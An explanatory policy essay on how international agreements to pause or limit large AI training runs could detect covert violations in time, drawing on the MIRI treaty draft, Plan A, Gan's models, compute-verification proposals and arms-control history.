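*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would aim to prevent surprise, and both countries could go on developing AI. If monitoring found a forbidden run only after the owner had trained and copied the model, Daley writes, it would provide "information, not a warning", because the owner would already have taken the most consequential step.

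He is right about a model that is dangerous as soon as somebody runs it, but the claim is too strong for other models. Nitze's standard depends on when the violation starts to benefit the violator. If a model must run for months on thousands of chips before it changes the military balance, finding it in its first week of use still gives warning.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has drafted a treaty that also relies on catching violations early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require tracking chips and checking how they are used, and it would ban research that leads toward superintelligence. If a state cheated, the others could respond with anything from sanctions to the destruction of its AI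 infrastructure.

A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. Warning time would depend heavily on the actual number. Repeating the training of Grok 4 would take about four years with 10,000 chips, but about a month with 500,000 working together. MIRI has no settled definition of the research it wants to ban. Its enforcement plan depends on world leaders coming to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because leaders who did not believe this would be unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centers.

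The AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, is more confident that covert projects would fail. Its proposal, Plan A, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, the group gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain. One reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. But the agreement would also slow China's open projects, so China would gain this way only if it had less to lose from a general slowdown than the United States.

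### Reasons to expect a slow advantage

Late detection would be more useful if AI took a long time to give its owner power over others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, offer several reasons to think it might. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

They argue that progress may be continuous, so no single improvement would let its owner dominate a rival one step behind. The owner might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics makes it doubtful that even a very capable model could get them built quickly. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI advances were unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

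Rivals can also close the gap. Catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's answers. It can also steal the leader's weights. AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, the highest of which would stop the best-equipped states. A rival that thought it was losing might resort to sabotage or missile strikes.

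*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States did not gain a durable lead over China in AI capability, even though it had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

The arguments about catching up are weaker for a covert project because they come from an open race, where followers keep working and can study the leader's products. States that comply with an agreement have stopped work, have no public version of a secret model to learn from, and could steal its weights only after finding out that it exists. The argument about manufacturing applies better, since a secret project would also have to build its weapons, and factories are easier to see than software.

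Other writers expect a much faster change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that if AI rapidly improved itself, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that large leads could open quickly if AI systems keep finding more efficient algorithms, and they call the matter an open question. A government would therefore have to design its monitoring without knowing who is right.

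### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an agreement intending to cheat. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and, a few hours later, help with online fraud. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips and chipmaking tools, without negotiating.

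Their best historical argument is that states can detect a violation and still fail to respond. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to enforce it. Iraq's unpunished use of poison gas supports the same point.

Their argument about verification is less convincing. An agreement could limit how much computing goes into training, which would not require inspectors to judge every task a model performs. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules for computing in data centers but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Denying chips to China also has a verification problem, because the United States has to know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.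 They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of the article containing the argument about verification.

### How much monitoring a decisive advantage requires

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that rivals can no longer stop its holder from imposing its will. The smaller that lead needs to be, the sooner monitors have to find a violation and the fewer hidden chips an agreement can tolerate.

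Gan works out whether detection would come in time when two equally advanced countries pause together. If one cheats, the other has to find the violation before the cheat builds a decisive lead. More monitoring makes timely detection more likely, but neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. The table shows how the result depends on how large a lead is decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed.

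| Decisive lead | Time to respond if cheating starts at once | If it starts after 1 year | If it starts after 2 years | How long both countries would pay for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Never |
| 9 months | 9 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 months |

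If any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring is enough, because the violator passes its rival immediately. But a government that expected a decisive lead to take several years could tolerate finding some violations late.

The definition of decisive also affects Gan's main example, in which the follower starts six months behind and the danger is that it overtakes the leader while the leader is still pausing. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The follower's secret advance therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is decisive, perhaps because its holder could use it to attack.

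A government also has to decide how much risk it will accept. In Gan's model, if monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of detecting one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the example's payoffs and a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat by making cheating no better than complying. That requires m to be about 0.03. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To protect against such a state by cutting its chance of success to 10 percent, with the same technology and window, m would have to be about 0.19, which is six times as high and more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

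Choosing between them is partly a political decision, as it was in earlier negotiations. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and governments had to decide how much of that uncertainty to accept. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

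*Trust but Quantify*, a comparison of 31 arms control agreements by Wan, Miars and colleagues, gives some broader support. It scores the strength of each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, using factors such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the ban on biological weapons scored only 19, while the first START treaty scored 59. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The scores depend on weights they chose, but the gap between these two treaties is too wide for the choice of weights to matter much.

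Beliefs about decisive advantage also affect whether states reach an agreement. Daley points out that states have reason to exchange warnings if neither expects a small lead to last. A leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to let a rival monitor it. So the leader is least willing to allow early detection when fast and lasting dominance seems likely, which is also when early detection is most needed.

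### Detecting violations during training

Warning time grows if monitors find the violation sooner. In the earlier example of a run that began a year into a pause, detection after eight months left less than three weeks of warning, while detection after one month would leave more than seven months.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes how such checks could work in a declared data center. Devices attached to the network cables would record the data passing between machines. The owner would keep the records and give the other side only a digital fingerprint of each, so any later alteration would show. Inspectors could choose records at random, and a secure computer would check them, revealing only the result. Developers would also have to register fingerprints of their unfinished models during training.

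Random checks can be powerful because a violator has to escape every one. If 1 percent of the recorded work were forbidden and the computer always recognized it, a sample of 500 records would reveal at least one violation 99 percent of the time. Cankaya wants the equipment to be installable in existing data centers within weeks or months. But the design is still a working draft, and it cannot check an undeclared site.

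MIRI suggests a simpler rule for monitored chips. Developers would report any training run above 10^22 operations, about one two-thousandth of what GPT-4 took, and hand over the code. Inspectors would check that the run used only approved methods. A covert project could still develop ideas in small experiments, but it would have to test them at scale on hidden chips.

### Rapid challenges

Once monitors see something odd, they need a quick way to find out what it is. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a right to demand inspections, but none has used it, which suggests that such a right may not be enough. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to make formal challenges when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose that certain anomalies in computing should trigger an inspection automatically,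 so that no government has to make an accusation first.

An automatic trigger would save time, but it would also respond to false alarms. Cankaya notes that a faulty record can result from an attempt to cheat, a software error or a cosmic ray. The parties would need to test the equipment beforehand to learn which errors are common. They would also need to agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of error or malice. Too many inspections could also weaken the agreement. Daley expects a state that fears espionage to disclose less, which leaves its rivals less certain and leads them to demand more access.

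### Responses settled in advance

Governments can lose as much time deciding what to do as they lose looking for a violation. Five years after finding the Krasnoyarsk radar, American officials were still arguing over whether to call it a material breach. In Gan's main example, the two countries will pay for enough monitoring for almost the first 19 months of the pause. That period falls to about 15 months if a response takes one month to carry out, and to about 11 if it takes two. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of competing firms, where a longer lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheat can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

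Daley therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on a series of penalties, such as tighter inspections and then the loss of market access. It makes sense to begin with steps that a government can reverse if the alarm proves false, such as suspending work on a suspect cluster. Bombing the cluster can't be reversed, and it might not eliminate the model, because the owner might already have copied it. But mild penalties may not deter a state that expects a decisive advantage, so early detection is still necessary even with a planned response.

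### Slowing the violator

States can also gain time by slowing a secret advance. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to just over 13. Better security at AI companies would help slow the spread of ideas, and limits on new chips would help slow the growth of research capacity. Limits on chips would also counter the shrinking of the window during a pause, which happens because both countries keep adding computing.

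A government cannot learn from any of this how much time it has, because a covert project does not report its progress. MIRI discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a violator could hide, to see how far it gets. The researcher who describes the idea is unsure whether it would resemble the tests that security teams run on their own defenses or mean that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff".
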